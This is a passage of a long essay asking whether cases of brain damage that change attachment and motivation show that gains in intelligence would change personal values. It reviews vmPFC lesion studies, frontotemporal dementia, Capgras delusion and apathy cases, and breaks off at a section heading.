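# Do Brain Damage and Gains in Intelligence Change Personal Values in the Same Way?

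## The question and the argument from brain damage

Personal values are the things a person cares about for their own sake and acts to protect, such as people, ideals and activities. Brain injury and disease can change them. A parent may lose interest in a child, and a conscientious worker may stop caring whether the work gets done. Some people infer from such cases that improving the brain can also change what a person cares about. On this view, someone whose intelligence rose far enough might no longer love the same people or hold the same ideals.

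The conclusion matters to anyone who hopes to raise human intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) asks whether amplifying human intelligence would raise or lower the existential risk from artificial general intelligence. tsvibt also refers readers to an overview of methods that briefly discusses value drift, a gradual change in what a person cares about that they did not choose and might not notice.

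The argument starts from a sound premise. For *Behind closed doors*, Bruinsma, Peetoom and colleagues (2022) interviewed the family of a Dutch father of three who had the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease that damages empathy and conduct early, often before memory. He had run the family business and made the rules at home. The family later placed his first symptoms about eight years before the diagnosis. He became indifferent, showed no empathy and took hardly any interest in other people. His wife thought he had lost interest in her, and she considered divorce. By the time of the interviews, the oldest son described him as "part of the furniture". The account comes only from relatives, because the father was too ill to take part, but few people would doubt that he had come to care less about others.

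### The argument in premises

Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. Damage to the brain can make a person stop caring about someone or something.
2. So a person's values depend on the brain.
3. So a person's values depend on cognitive capacity.
4. A large gain in intelligence is a large change in cognitive capacity.
5. So a large gain in intelligence would change a person's values.

Cognitive capacity means how well a person reasons, learns, remembers and solves problems, as distinct from what they care about. The weak step is the move from 2 to 3, because many things depend on the brain without depending on intelligence. For instance, damage to certain visual areas can leave a patient unable to see motion but still able to see stationary objects. Seeing motion therefore depends on the brain, but nobody concludes from this that getting much better at algebra would change how a person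 sees motion.

That example comes from *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated* (Gennaro and Fishman, 2015), which uses the argument for a different purpose, to argue that there is no life after death. Gennaro and Fishman's "dependence thesis" holds that human consciousness depends on the functioning of individual brains. They support it with a long list of losses of perception, memory, language, emotion, empathy, and personality after brain damage, with Phineas Gage as the classic case. They also argue in terms of probability that such losses are just what we would expect if the mind depends entirely on the brain, and very surprising if the mind can function without one.

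This is a good argument for premise 2, but it doesn't support premise 3, because the same losses are equally likely whether caring depends on reasoning ability or on separate tissue that the same injury happened to damage. Premise 3 depends on which of these is true, but Gennaro and Fishman don't need to decide, because death destroys every part of the brain.

Some of their evidence counts against premise 3. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, links perceptions and choices to emotional value. Gennaro and Fishman report that people with damage there are poor at judging what an option is worth to them compared with the alternatives. Prefrontal damage can also impair decision-making while leaving working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, intact, so poor working memory can't be the only cause of the bad decisions. But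 working memory is only one part of cognitive capacity, and a patient might have lost some other part.

The 2026 systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* attributes the unusual moral choices of people with behavioural frontotemporal dementia to a social and emotional deficit rather than to a general failure of planning and control. The studies it covers relied mainly on hypothetical dilemmas, such as those about runaway trolleys, which do not directly test whether a father cares about his daughter.

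A defender of the inference could drop premise 3 and argue only that greater intelligence would need a physically different brain, which may have different values. That is true, but learning the piano also physically changes the brain, so the same argument applies to it. To show that greater intelligence would change a person's values, one has to know whether the physical change affects the parts of the brain that those values depend on.

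### What counts as a changed value

Those parts are the evaluative circuits, the brain systems that attach feeling, worth and motivation to people, things and actions. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (Brosch and Sander, 2013) reviews imaging studies of these circuits. When people choose between rewards as different as food, money and a good reputation, activity in a network that includes the vmPFC, the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the insula tracks how much they value each option. Broad ideals may draw on somewhat different regions. In an experiment by Brosch and his colleagues, this network responded when participants rated how much they liked activities such as playing tennis. When they rated the importance of behaviour such as correcting injustice, the medial prefrontal cortex, which other studies connect with thinking about oneself, and the dorsal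 striatum responded more strongly. Brosch and Sander knew of no other imaging study with that result and asked for a replication.

Psychologists usually mean broad ideals when they speak of values. Brosch and Sander define "core values" as stable motives that guide choices across many situations, and they list the ten that the psychologist Schwartz found across cultures, including benevolence, security, achievement and tradition. Here, personal values also include particular people. An emotional attachment is a lasting bond of feeling to a particular person, place or thing, and it can diverge from a person's ideals. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, asked seven patients and seven healthy people which value they most tried to live by. Three patients and one healthy person named kindness,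 and one patient spoke of giving and receiving love. The sample is tiny and the patients were at a mild stage. Even so, a patient might give such an answer after he has stopped asking his family how they are.

Whether the patient still values kindness is closely related to a question philosophers dispute: can someone hold a moral belief without being motivated by it? Some hold that moral beliefs motivate by their nature, so a patient who calls an act wrong but has no motivation to avoid it cannot really believe it is wrong. Michael Cholbi defends this view of people with vmPFC damage. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies replies that Cholbi cannot explain the patients' behaviour without granting them moral beliefs. If she is right, a person can judge something good and not care about it. But a personal value requires caring and acting as well as judging,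 so on either view the patient has lost part of what it takes to value kindness.

Several other changes look from the outside like a change in values. Loss of self-control is the most familiar. A man who shouts at his children after a head injury and is ashamed an hour later has not stopped loving them. People can also lose the drive to do something they still want to do. Donnelly, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment priorities from the perspectives of people with dementia with Lewy bodies*, spoke to eight people with a common form of dementia that affects thinking, movement, sleep and mood. One described wanting to go and do something and losing the motivation within a couple of seconds. Another said that he loved his wife but could not cuddle or reassure her, and that when their youngest daughter died he grieved for 20 minutes. His feelings had plainly changed, but he called such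 changes his "biggest challenge", which is hard to understand unless he still cared about being a loving husband.

Mood is another confounder. *Dissociation of depression from apathy in traumatic brain injury* describes a man who, eight years after being hit by a train, cried easily, saw no point in friends and rarely started anything himself. Sadness might explain much of this, in which case his old interests could return as the sadness lifted. But mood cannot fully explain the changes in every patient. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, a 2019 review of people who became antisocial after brain damage, includes several who lost empathy, embarrassment and guilt while their everyday mood stayed normal.

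Other changes affect only the means to the same end, and these matter most for gains in intelligence. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, imagines someone who likes chocolates and believes that a yellow box contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they stop wanting it, but they like chocolates as much as before. A more intelligent person would presumably correct many mistaken beliefs of this kind. If every such correction counted as a change of values, premise 5 would be trivially true.

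Ammann distrusts the distinction when people push it too far. One can always invent a deeper value, such as pleasure, that stayed fixed while the others changed, but a theory that fits every possible change doesn't explain any of them. A rough test is to put the chocolates back in the box and see whether the interest returns. Ammann also distinguishes replacing an old value from adding a new one and from refining one already held, as when someone who used to avoid false statements comes to avoid misleading true ones as well. People who worry that intelligence would destroy love are worried about replacement.

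Finally, a person may keep a value and lose the ability to live by it. Van Bost, Van Damme and Crombez (2017), in *The role of acceptance and values in quality of life*, gave Schwartz's values questionnaire to 68 people with brain injuries and then asked how well their lives matched their values. The average answer was 4.4 out of 7. A better match was associated with a better quality of life, but none of the ten values on the questionnaire was. The study had no answers from before the injuries, so it cannot show whether the values had changed.

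### Three kinds of symmetry

Even if a loss of capacity did change values, we would still need to explain how a gain compares. The claim that "the same thing would happen in reverse" can mean at least three things.

Opposite-direction symmetry is the claim that a gain in capacity moves values the opposite way from a loss. For example, if losing intelligence weakens a mother's attachment to her son, gaining intelligence strengthens it. Any-change symmetry is the claim that any large change from a brain's usual state, whether a loss or a gain, disturbs values. The reasoning is that each part of the brain developed to work with the other parts as they are, so a large change in either direction may disrupt how they work together. Evidential symmetry is the claim that researchers can use what they learn from losses of capacity to predict the effects of gains.

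Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others. Even if a large loss of capacity sharply weakens attachment, what a large gain might do remains an open question.

| Attachment after a large gain | Opposite-direction symmetry | Any-change symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Grows so strong that the person cannot let others go | True | True |
| Grows very slightly | True | False |
| Weakens sharply | False | True |
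| Stays as it was | False | False |

Evidential symmetry can be true or false in every row. In the last row, suppose that severe losses weakened attachment but mild losses did not. A researcher might correctly guess that the effect had levelled off and that gains would not change attachment either. The researcher would have used losses to predict the effect of gains, although the two have different effects. In the second row, suppose that attachment grows a little because a cleverer mother finds easier work and has more time for her son. Opposite-direction symmetry is then true, but no study of injuries would have revealed it.

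People who fear that greater intelligence would erode love must either assume any-change symmetry, meaning that a gain in intelligence would harm love just as a loss does, or have a separate reason to expect harm from a gain. Cases of patients who lose both intelligence and love support neither. Taken at face value, these cases suggest that more intelligence would bring more love.

### A simple model

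A small equation makes the dispute over premise 3 easier to see:

change in values ≈ a × (change in cognitive capacity) + b × (change in evaluative circuits)

The number *a* is how far values move per unit of change in capacity when the evaluative circuits stay the same, and *b* is how far they move per unit of change in the circuits when capacity stays the same. According to premise 3, *a* is not zero, and premise 5 requires it to be large enough to matter. In a patient with both kinds of damage, we can observe only the combined effect on values.

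In an invented example, researchers measure attachment on a 100-point scale in three groups of patients. The first group has lost 15 IQ points and has damage to the evaluative circuits, and its attachment scores have dropped by 9 points. Scores have dropped by 1 point in the second group, which has only the IQ loss, and by 8 points in the third, which has only the circuit damage.

Someone who saw only the first group would divide 9 by 15 and conclude that attachment falls by 0.6 points for each IQ point lost. In the group with only the IQ loss, the figure is 1 divided by 15, or about 0.07. The first estimate is nine times as high as it should be because it attributes to the IQ loss 8 points that came from damage to the circuits.

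The model predicts that a gain of 15 IQ points that leaves the circuits alone would raise attachment by 1 point, so the equation assumes opposite-direction symmetry. An equation for any-change symmetry would use only the size of the change in capacity, so that a gain of 15 points would also lower attachment by 1 point. Data from patients who have only lost capacity fit both versions equally well. Such data can show that *a* is small for losses, but not whether a gain would raise or lower attachment.

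The second term also matters when intelligence increases. Suppose a drug adds 15 IQ points but also does half as much harm to the circuits as the injury did. The model predicts that attachment would rise by 1 point because of the added intelligence and fall by 4 because of the harm, a net loss of 3. The person would be cleverer, but the drug's side effect would leave them less attached.

The two kinds of damage are harder to separate in real patients. When Bruinsma and colleagues returned to the Dutch family after four months, the father had become more disoriented in time and could no longer grasp basic everyday facts. An observer who first met him then would have seen both losses and could not have told which came first. The two kinds of damage may also compound each other. A man whose feelings have dulled may still be able to work out that his wife needs comforting, but not once his reasoning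 fails too. If the first group in the example had dropped by 12 points instead of 9, the extra 3 would come from the two kinds of damage acting together.

The equation also leaves out the experience of being ill. The scoping review *A meaningful everyday life experienced by adults with acquired neurological impairments* found nine studies that reported changed personal values after neurological illness or injury. Some participants no longer took life for granted and valued close relationships more. One of the nine studies was about spinal cord injury, which can drastically change a person's life without damaging the brain's evaluative circuits. A fair comparison would therefore also need a group of people who are seriously ill but have healthy brains.

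Lastly, the model is linear, so it assumes that each additional IQ point has the same effect. This is a reasonable approximation for small changes but rarely for larger ones. Multiplying 0.07 by 100 gives 7 points of attachment for a gain of 100 IQ points, but this shouldn't be read as a forecast, because nothing in the data from the three groups shows that the relationship stays linear so far outside the measured range.

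## Injuries that change feeling and attachment but spare intelligence

Families of people with head injuries often say that their relative has become a different person. Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, reviewed 101 studies of such changes in adults and pooled the results of the 17 that measured how common the changes are. Nine of the 17 counted any broad change in personality, and their pooled rate was 68.1%. The other eight counted only people diagnosed with a personality disorder, and their pooled rate was about 29%.

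The lower figure hardly changed when Burns and colleagues corrected for weaknesses in the studies, but the higher one fell to 42.5% when they allowed for small studies that may have gone unpublished, and to 51.2% when they allowed for poor methods. They cautiously conclude that roughly a third to a half of patients change. The changes also tend to last. In one group of people with severe injuries, relatives saw personality changes in 60% of patients after one year and in 74% after five, though fewer families took part at five years.

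None of these figures gives the share of patients whose values changed. Burns and colleagues listed the signs that each study counted as part of personality change, and the ones closest to love are near the bottom:

| Sign | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Irritability or frustration | 21 |
| Depression | 17 |
| Outbursts of anger | 14 |
| Apathy or emotional withdrawal | 8 |
| Loss of empathy | 3 |
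| Changes in intimacy, closeness or warmth | 2 |
| Estrangement from family or worse relationships | 2 |

These numbers count studies, not patients, so they reflect what researchers looked for. A study of a man who becomes irritable but loves his children as much as before can count toward the 68.1%, while a study of a man who stays polite but no longer cares about them might not. Burns and colleagues also left out studies of emotion that did not mention personality change, so they may have missed some research on lost empathy. The low numbers therefore show only that few of these studies would have detected it if someone stopped loving another person after a head injury, not that this rarely happens.

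Asking patients and their relatives doesn't settle the question either. In a five-year follow-up of 19 people with severe injuries, 69% of the patients and 80% of the relatives thought the patient's personality had changed, but they hardly agreed on which traits.

The location of a brain injury makes a large difference to whether it changes personality. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* covers 1,027 people with head injuries. Of those with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, 52.7% had a personality disorder, compared with 11.0% of the rest. People who undergo forensic assessment are not typical patients, but a nearly fivefold gap would be hard to explain if damage anywhere in the brain changed personality equally.

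Head injuries usually harm many parts of the brain at once, including parts that support reasoning. To separate the effects of damage on feeling from its effects on intelligence, researchers have studied people with damage in one small area, often after a tumour, a stroke or a burst blood vessel. They have most often studied damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) for this purpose.

### How the vmPFC gives choices emotional weight

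The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is an influential account of what the vmPFC does. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) compares it with several decades of research on patients.

Suppose a father is deciding whether to skip his daughter's school play. He imagines that she will be disappointed. His vmPFC links this thought to the feelings that similar outcomes gave him in the past and sets off a faint version of them in his body, such as a faster heartbeat or sweating. These bodily signals, the "somatic markers", make skipping the play less attractive, sometimes before he has weighed the reasons for and against it.

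A father with vmPFC damage can still predict that his daughter will be disappointed, but the thought no longer makes him feel bad, so her disappointment has little effect on his choice. He might still feel bad if he saw her cry. Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara propose that people need the vmPFC for emotions that come from thoughts and memories, but not for emotions that come directly from what is happening in front of them.

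Much of the evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks and win or lose money with each card. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it, but the payouts are too complicated to track consciously. Healthy players gradually choose the good decks more often, and they start to sweat slightly just before they draw from a bad one. People with vmPFC damage don't sweat before these draws, and they keep choosing the bad decks.

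Their preferences can also be unstable. A patient may prefer one item to a second and the second to a third, but choose the third over the first. In another experiment, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. These findings suggest that a mother with vmPFC damage might care about her son much more on some occasions than on others, even if she cares no less on average.

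The theory leaves several findings unexplained. Damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes also makes people gamble poorly, apparently because it weakens planning and control. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people with vmPFC damage feel less regret, perhaps because some patients' damage reached neighbouring areas. Many patients also become angrier and more easily frustrated, so the damage does not dull every emotion.

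These patients also have some intellectual impairments. Some confabulate, meaning they report false memories without intending to deceive. In one study, researchers asked patients what they would do about everyday problems, such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. The patients came up with fewer workable solutions than other people did.

If values depend on cognitive capacity, these injuries may mean that IQ tests miss the capacity that matters. But then a person could gain many IQ points without any change in that capacity, so we would need a new argument that higher intelligence leads to different values.

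### Phineas Gage and EVR

Phineas Gage is the most famous person with this kind of damage, but his case is one of the least useful for this question. In 1848 Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, was packing sand over an explosive charge when his iron rod shot through the left side of his skull. He survived. In *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, Loring and Meador (2006) trace how his story changed over the next 20 years.

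Gage's doctor, John Harlow, at first wrote mainly about his physical recovery. He noted that Gage's memory was as good as ever but that Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles. Henry Bigelow of Harvard then examined Gage and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Doctors who doubted that different parts of the brain have different jobs cited Gage as evidence. In 1868, Harlow finally published the description that people remember. He wrote that the capable foreman had become profane, impatient and obstinate, that he dropped his plans as soon as he had made them, and that his employers would not take him back.

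After his accident, Gage worked at a stable in New Hampshire and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for about seven years. A coach driver had to keep to a schedule, handle a team of horses and get along with passengers. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who wrote the history *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000), corrected the many retellings, some with invented details, in which Gage drifts through the rest of his life unable to hold a job. Macmillan argues that Gage regained much of his ability to live among other people. If so, Harlow's description fits only the first years after the accident.

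Nobody could have measured Gage's intelligence, because IQ tests did not exist yet. There is also very little evidence that he stopped loving anyone. According to Harlow's 1868 paper, Gage's mother said that he entertained his young nephews and nieces with tall stories and became very fond of children, horses and dogs.

EVR, a patient known only by these initials, is a much better case. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985. He had been a successful accountant, careful and responsible. At 35 he had surgery for a large tumour that pressed on both frontal lobes, and the operation damaged his vmPFC on both sides. Afterwards he put his savings into a building business with a former coworker who had been fired, and he lost everything. He lost several jobs because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, and he remarried and divorced again. He spent some days entirely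 on shaving and washing his hair, and he refused to throw away dead houseplants or broken fans.

Two years after the operation, EVR's verbal IQ was 120. His performance IQ, which covers tasks such as puzzles and visual patterns, was 108, and he scored 140 on a standard memory scale. The average on each is about 100. He also did well on a card-sorting test that clinicians use to detect frontal damage. One assessor concluded from such good results that EVR's problems were emotional, not neurological, and that psychotherapy could help.

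EVR could also say what other people ought to do. An examiner told him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the man had resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge him. Eslinger and Damasio thought that he still knew the normal patterns of social behaviour and could recall them when asked, but that real situations no longer brought them to mind.

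EVR's case shows clearly that a person's conduct can deteriorate severely while his IQ stays high, but it is much weaker evidence about love. Accounts of his manner differ. Loring and Meador call his manners and temper appropriate, whereas *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* describes a severe loss of social tact. His wife left him, but a man who loses the family's savings and cannot keep a job may drive away a wife he still loves. Neither account establishes what EVR felt about her.

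### Moral dilemmas

Six real patients come close to the invented group in the previous section, which had damage to the evaluative circuits and no loss of IQ. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) describes these adults, who had vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain and IQs from 84 to 143. All six had weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. A neuropsychologist used interviews and reports from relatives to rate each patient's loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Five received the worst possible rating on all three, and the sixth had milder losses. The patient with an IQ of 143 got the same ratings as the patient with an IQ of 84, so in this small group a high IQ did not protect social feeling.

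Koenigs and colleagues compared these patients with 12 healthy people and with 12 people with brain damage outside the areas most important for emotion. Everyone answered yes or no to 50 imaginary scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were moral but impersonal, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. In the other 21, participants had to say whether they would harm someone directly, for example by pushing one person off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

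The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. They also agreed on eight of the personal ones, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient with vmPFC damage said no to that. The groups differed on the 13 personal scenarios where members of the comparison groups disagreed among themselves, such as whether to smother one's own baby to save a number of people. In these cases, the odds that a patient with vmPFC damage would approve of the harm were 4.7 times those for a healthy person and 5.4 times those for someone with other brain damage. These estimates are rough because only six patients had vmPFC damage, and the comparison with healthy people barely reached statistical significance.

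In Koenigs and colleagues' explanation, the patients still know that harming people is wrong and that saving more lives is better, so they answer as everyone else does when only one of these rules applies. When the two conflict, most people feel a strong aversion to harming someone with their own hands, which often decides their answer. The patients feel little of this aversion, so they are more likely to choose the option that saves more lives.

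The smothering scenario doesn't show whether these patients still love their children. A parent could love a child as much as ever and still judge that saving many people comes first, while a patient who feels nothing may refuse to abandon a baby because they know it is wrong. The experiment measures judgements about imaginary strangers and babies, but it does show that a feeling which normally shapes such judgements can disappear in people who reason well.

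Other findings suggest that vmPFC damage may also change people's broad ideals and how they treat strangers. Schneider and Koenigs cite experiments in which people with such damage shared less money with anonymous partners and repaid them less reliably, and a study in which patients held stronger authoritarian and fundamentalist beliefs. These differences are closer to changes in values than making a bad investment is, though being less generous to an anonymous partner is very different from loving a wife less.

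### Which damage goes with which change

*Lesions in different prefrontal sectors are associated with different types of acquired personality disturbances* (Barrash, Bruss and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, tested whether damage to different parts of the frontal lobes affects personality differently, and whether intelligence plays a role. It included 182 adults, each with a single stable area of brain damage, half in the prefrontal cortex and half elsewhere. A spouse or other relative rated each patient on 30 characteristics, both as they were before the damage and as they were now. The researchers used 15 of these characteristics to score four kinds of personality disturbance.

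| Disturbance | Main signs | Damage that best predicted it | Did IQ or memory scores go with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and social | Irritability, insensitivity, inappropriate behaviour | vmPFC, especially on the left | No |
| Reduced emotion | Blunted feeling, apathy and withdrawal without depression | Upper middle part of the frontal lobes, or the outer part on both sides, depending on the analysis | No |
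| Poor planning and control | Lack of planning, persistence and initiative | vmPFC, or the outer part of the frontal lobes on both sides, depending on the analysis | Yes |
| Distress | Anxiety, depression, feeling overwhelmed | No prefrontal area | Yes |

The last column bears directly on the number *a* in the earlier equation, which is how far values move with cognitive capacity when the evaluative circuits stay the same. If losing intelligence made people cold or insensitive, patients with lower cognitive test scores should have had more of the first two disturbances. But Barrash and colleagues found no significant correlation between either disturbance and any of the tests. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review comparing humans with monkeys, describes a similar division. Damage to the lower and middle parts of the frontal lobes tends to blunt emotion and empathy, while damage to the outer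 parts tends to impair working memory, attention and planning. Damage to the lower and middle parts can come from a burst blood vessel or frontotemporal dementia.

This is good evidence against a strong link between intelligence and warmth, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. With 182 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the link Barrash and colleagues reported between vmPFC damage and poor planning was only about that strong. Patients with reduced emotion also often had poor planning (a correlation of 0.52), and poor planning was associated with lower IQ. Many families will therefore see a relative become both colder and less capable, and may reasonably but wrongly suppose that one change caused the other.

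The location of the damage did not explain very much either. Gender alone accounted for 4.1% of the differences between patients in emotional and social disturbance, and adding vmPFC damage raised this to 8.7%, an increase of less than five percentage points. The figure is higher when the analysis separates left-sided from right-sided damage, but most of the variation still comes from other factors. This may be partly because evaluative circuits extend well beyond the vmPFC. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* lists similar antisocial changes after damage to the front of the temporal lobes, the hypothalamus and other parts of the frontal lobes.

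The ratings also did not cover attachment itself. "Insensitivity" describes how a patient treats people. A wife could give her husband a poor rating because he no longer notices when she is upset, even if he still loves her.

### Lost belief or lost motivation

EVR knew what a psychiatrist owes his patient, yet he managed his own obligations badly. Cholbi, who defends motivational internalism, and Roskies disagree about what someone like him has lost. *Moral judgment and motivation*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a strong form of internalism in which anyone who sincerely judges an act right must have some motivation to do it, even if something else, such as self-interest, outweighs it. Strong internalism is false if people with vmPFC damage sincerely judge that an act is right but feel no motivation at all to do it.

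The two philosophers agree that the patients make moral judgements, understand moral concepts and reason normally about morality, but lack the corresponding motivation. However, Cholbi denies that the judgements express beliefs.

Cholbi argues that a person can reason well about morality using only "if" statements. Someone can see that if it is wrong to enslave people then it is wrong to sell them, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replies that such a person could not say directly whether selling people is wrong, because to say yes they must also accept that enslaving people is wrong. The patients, however, answer direct questions the same way other people do.

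Cholbi could say that the patients suppose these things without believing them. Roskies points out that he would then have to explain how brain damage could turn a lifetime of moral beliefs into suppositions with exactly the same content. A much simpler explanation is that the patients still have the beliefs.

Cholbi also argues that we normally doubt someone believes a thing if they never act as though they do, and he sees no reason to trust what the patients say over what they do. Roskies thinks this argument is circular because it assumes the claim in dispute, that people who believe an act is right are motivated to do it. If Cholbi means only that people are usually motivated, then the patients may be exceptions.

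His last argument is that people with vmPFC damage have trouble reading other people's minds, so they may also misread their own and report beliefs they don't have. But these patients pass ordinary tests of whether they understand that someone else has a false belief. They do badly when the question also involves that person's feelings, as one would expect if they have lost emotion but kept the concept of belief.

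Roskies proposes that in a healthy adult, the vmPFC connects moral thinking to the brain systems for emotion and motivation, and that damage cuts this connection but leaves the thinking intact. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who cannot form new memories of facts and events but keep many old ones. She suggests that people similarly need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts in childhood but not to keep them.

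This predicts that damage in infancy does more harm than damage in adulthood, and the few known cases fit. Schneider and Koenigs describe an experiment in which people with early vmPFC damage approved of blatantly selfish violence that people with adult damage rejected. But a child who behaves badly from the age of three also grows up with different friends, punishments and schooling, which may explain part of the difference.

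*Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* proposes a compromise in which people with vmPFC damage do judge what they ought to do, but more weakly than other people. Weak judgements motivate weakly, so the patient's desire for larger and quicker rewards outweighs them. This would save internalism, and it fits a patient who sometimes behaves well. But the proposal is as circular as the argument from behaviour unless the strength of a judgement can be measured independently of how much the person acts on it.

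The whole dispute also depends on the assumption that the patients lack moral motivation, which their everyday failures don't always show. EVR may have come late to work because he did not care about his duty to his employer, or he may have cared but been unable to finish shaving in time.

None of these positions attributes the loss to weaker reasoning. If Roskies is right, moral motivation depends on a physical connection that a person could lose without becoming less intelligent. A gain in intelligence that left this connection intact would improve the person's moral reasoning without changing the link between reasoning and action. They might reach different conclusions about what is right, but they would still be motivated to act on them.

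### Spouses, children and impostors

Direct reports that someone with a focal injury stopped loving a spouse or child are hard to find. Burns and colleagues found one qualitative study of partners, which involved five women whose husbands or boyfriends had suffered head injuries one to seven years earlier. Three of the five felt that they were living with a fundamentally changed person, and the relationships kept getting worse. The study describes the women's experiences, so it cannot establish whether the men loved them less. Serious head injuries also often impair thinking.

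Two patients whose frontal lobes were damaged very early in life later neglected their own children. Loring and Meador describe a woman who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months old, which injured her vmPFC and the front tips of her frontal lobes. She seemed to recover within days. As a teenager she stole and was violent, and when she had a baby at 18 she showed no sensitivity to its needs. A man who had lost part of his right frontal lobe in a tumour operation at three months old fathered a child and did nothing to care for it. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients like these score roughly normally on intelligence tests.

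Both people had ordinary intelligence and showed little sign of parental care, but neither had lost an attachment to a child. They may never have developed the ability to form one, so their cases are a poor guide to what would happen to a mother who already loved her son when her brain changed. The wife of the Dutch father in the previous section described this kind of loss, but his disease spread and he eventually lost his understanding too.

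People with Capgras delusion recognise a loved one's appearance but don't feel the usual warmth toward them. They believe that an identical impostor has replaced someone close, most often a spouse or parent. The delusion can follow brain injury, dementia or psychosis. A man may agree that the woman in his kitchen has his wife's face, voice and clothes and still insist that she is not his wife.

In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed an explanation for Capgras delusion. They suggested that when we see someone we love, one process in the brain identifies the face and another produces a feeling of familiarity and warmth. If damage stops only the second process, a man recognizes his wife's face but doesn't have the usual feeling, and he concludes that she must be somebody else. Later experiments supported the first part of this account. Most people's skin sweats slightly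 more when they see a familiar face than a stranger's, but this difference was missing in people with Capgras delusion.

The missing feeling cannot be the whole cause, because some people with vmPFC damage also lack this response to familiar faces and never suspect an impostor. Many researchers therefore think the delusion also requires a second fault, an impaired ability to reject implausible ideas. This makes Capgras delusion only a partial example of damaged feeling with spared intelligence, even when the patient is otherwise sensible.

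It is also an unusual example of lost attachment. Some patients worry about the missing wife and want her back, while they treat the woman in front of them with suspicion. Such a man still loves his wife but has lost the feeling that would let him know she is there.

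## Changes to motivation and emotion in both directions

Most of the patients described so far lost feeling or concern for others and did not get it back. But some patients have regained the drive they lost, and others have come to want things far too much. A few people even seemed easier to live with after a brain injury, according to their relatives. These cases matter because if evaluative circuits could only weaken, we could learn little from brain damage about gains of any kind.

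The clearest cases involve the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help start actions, and dopamine, a chemical messenger these structures depend on.

### Losing drive but not intelligence

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, who at 41 had strokes on both sides of his brain in the globus pallidus, a part of the basal ganglia. He recovered physically within days, but he went from exuberant and outgoing to reserved, and took little interest in other people. He lost his job and never got round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but when he moved to a new apartment he left his music system in pieces because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

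KD had apathy, which in neurology means a loss of initiative and interest that sadness does not explain. He scored 8 out of 12 on an apathy scale where anything above 4 is abnormal, but he showed no sign of depression on three depression scales. His verbal IQ, performance IQ, strength and coordination were all normal.

It is harder to say whether KD's values had changed. Unlike the man with Lewy body dementia who was troubled that he could no longer comfort his wife, KD seemed hardly concerned about how he had changed. That makes it more likely that he had stopped caring about some things, not just lost the ability to act on them.

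A younger man, LD, lost even more. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed him for three years after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation and damaged his basal ganglia on both sides. After a 15-day coma, he spoke and acted only when prompted. He reported complete mental emptiness and no feelings, though he thought an exceptionally intense event might make him feel something.

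Three years after the overdose, LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He reported stronger emotions and had started dreaming again. Between the 15th and the 36th month, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. His cognitive capacity hardly changed over the same period, although he got better at listing words. His verbal IQ rose from 79 to 84, his score on a test of reasoning with patterns fell from 99 to 92, and he still needed help to plan anything complicated.

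Riveros and colleagues explain this by the location of the damage. They think the lower part of the basal ganglia mainly supports motivation and the upper part mainly supports planning and reasoning. LD's lower part was less badly damaged than the upper part, so it could recover.

Riveros and colleagues also cite two earlier patients with damage to different parts of the globus pallidus. One had damage to the lower part and lost drive but could still plan. The other had damage to the upper part and planned badly but kept his drive. Since each ability can fail without the other, neither can depend entirely on the other. One patient like LD would be weak evidence for this, because motivation might simply heal faster than reasoning.

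Apathy sometimes accompanies impaired thinking. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes Levy and Dubois's proposal that apathy has several forms. In the emotional form, which they connect with damage to the lower and middle frontal lobes and the ventral striatum, people stop caring about outcomes. In the cognitive form, which they connect with damage to the outer frontal lobes, people do less because they cannot work out what to do. According to *Neurocognitive Psychiatric and Neuropsychological Alterations in Parkinson's Disease*, about a third of people with Parkinson's disease have apathy, and those who do are more likely to develop dementia later.

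That doesn't mean failing reasoning causes the apathy, because Parkinson's disease spreads and can damage the circuits for motivation and reasoning separately. KD's damage didn't spread, and he lost interest in life while his IQ was normal.

### Restoring motivation with a drug

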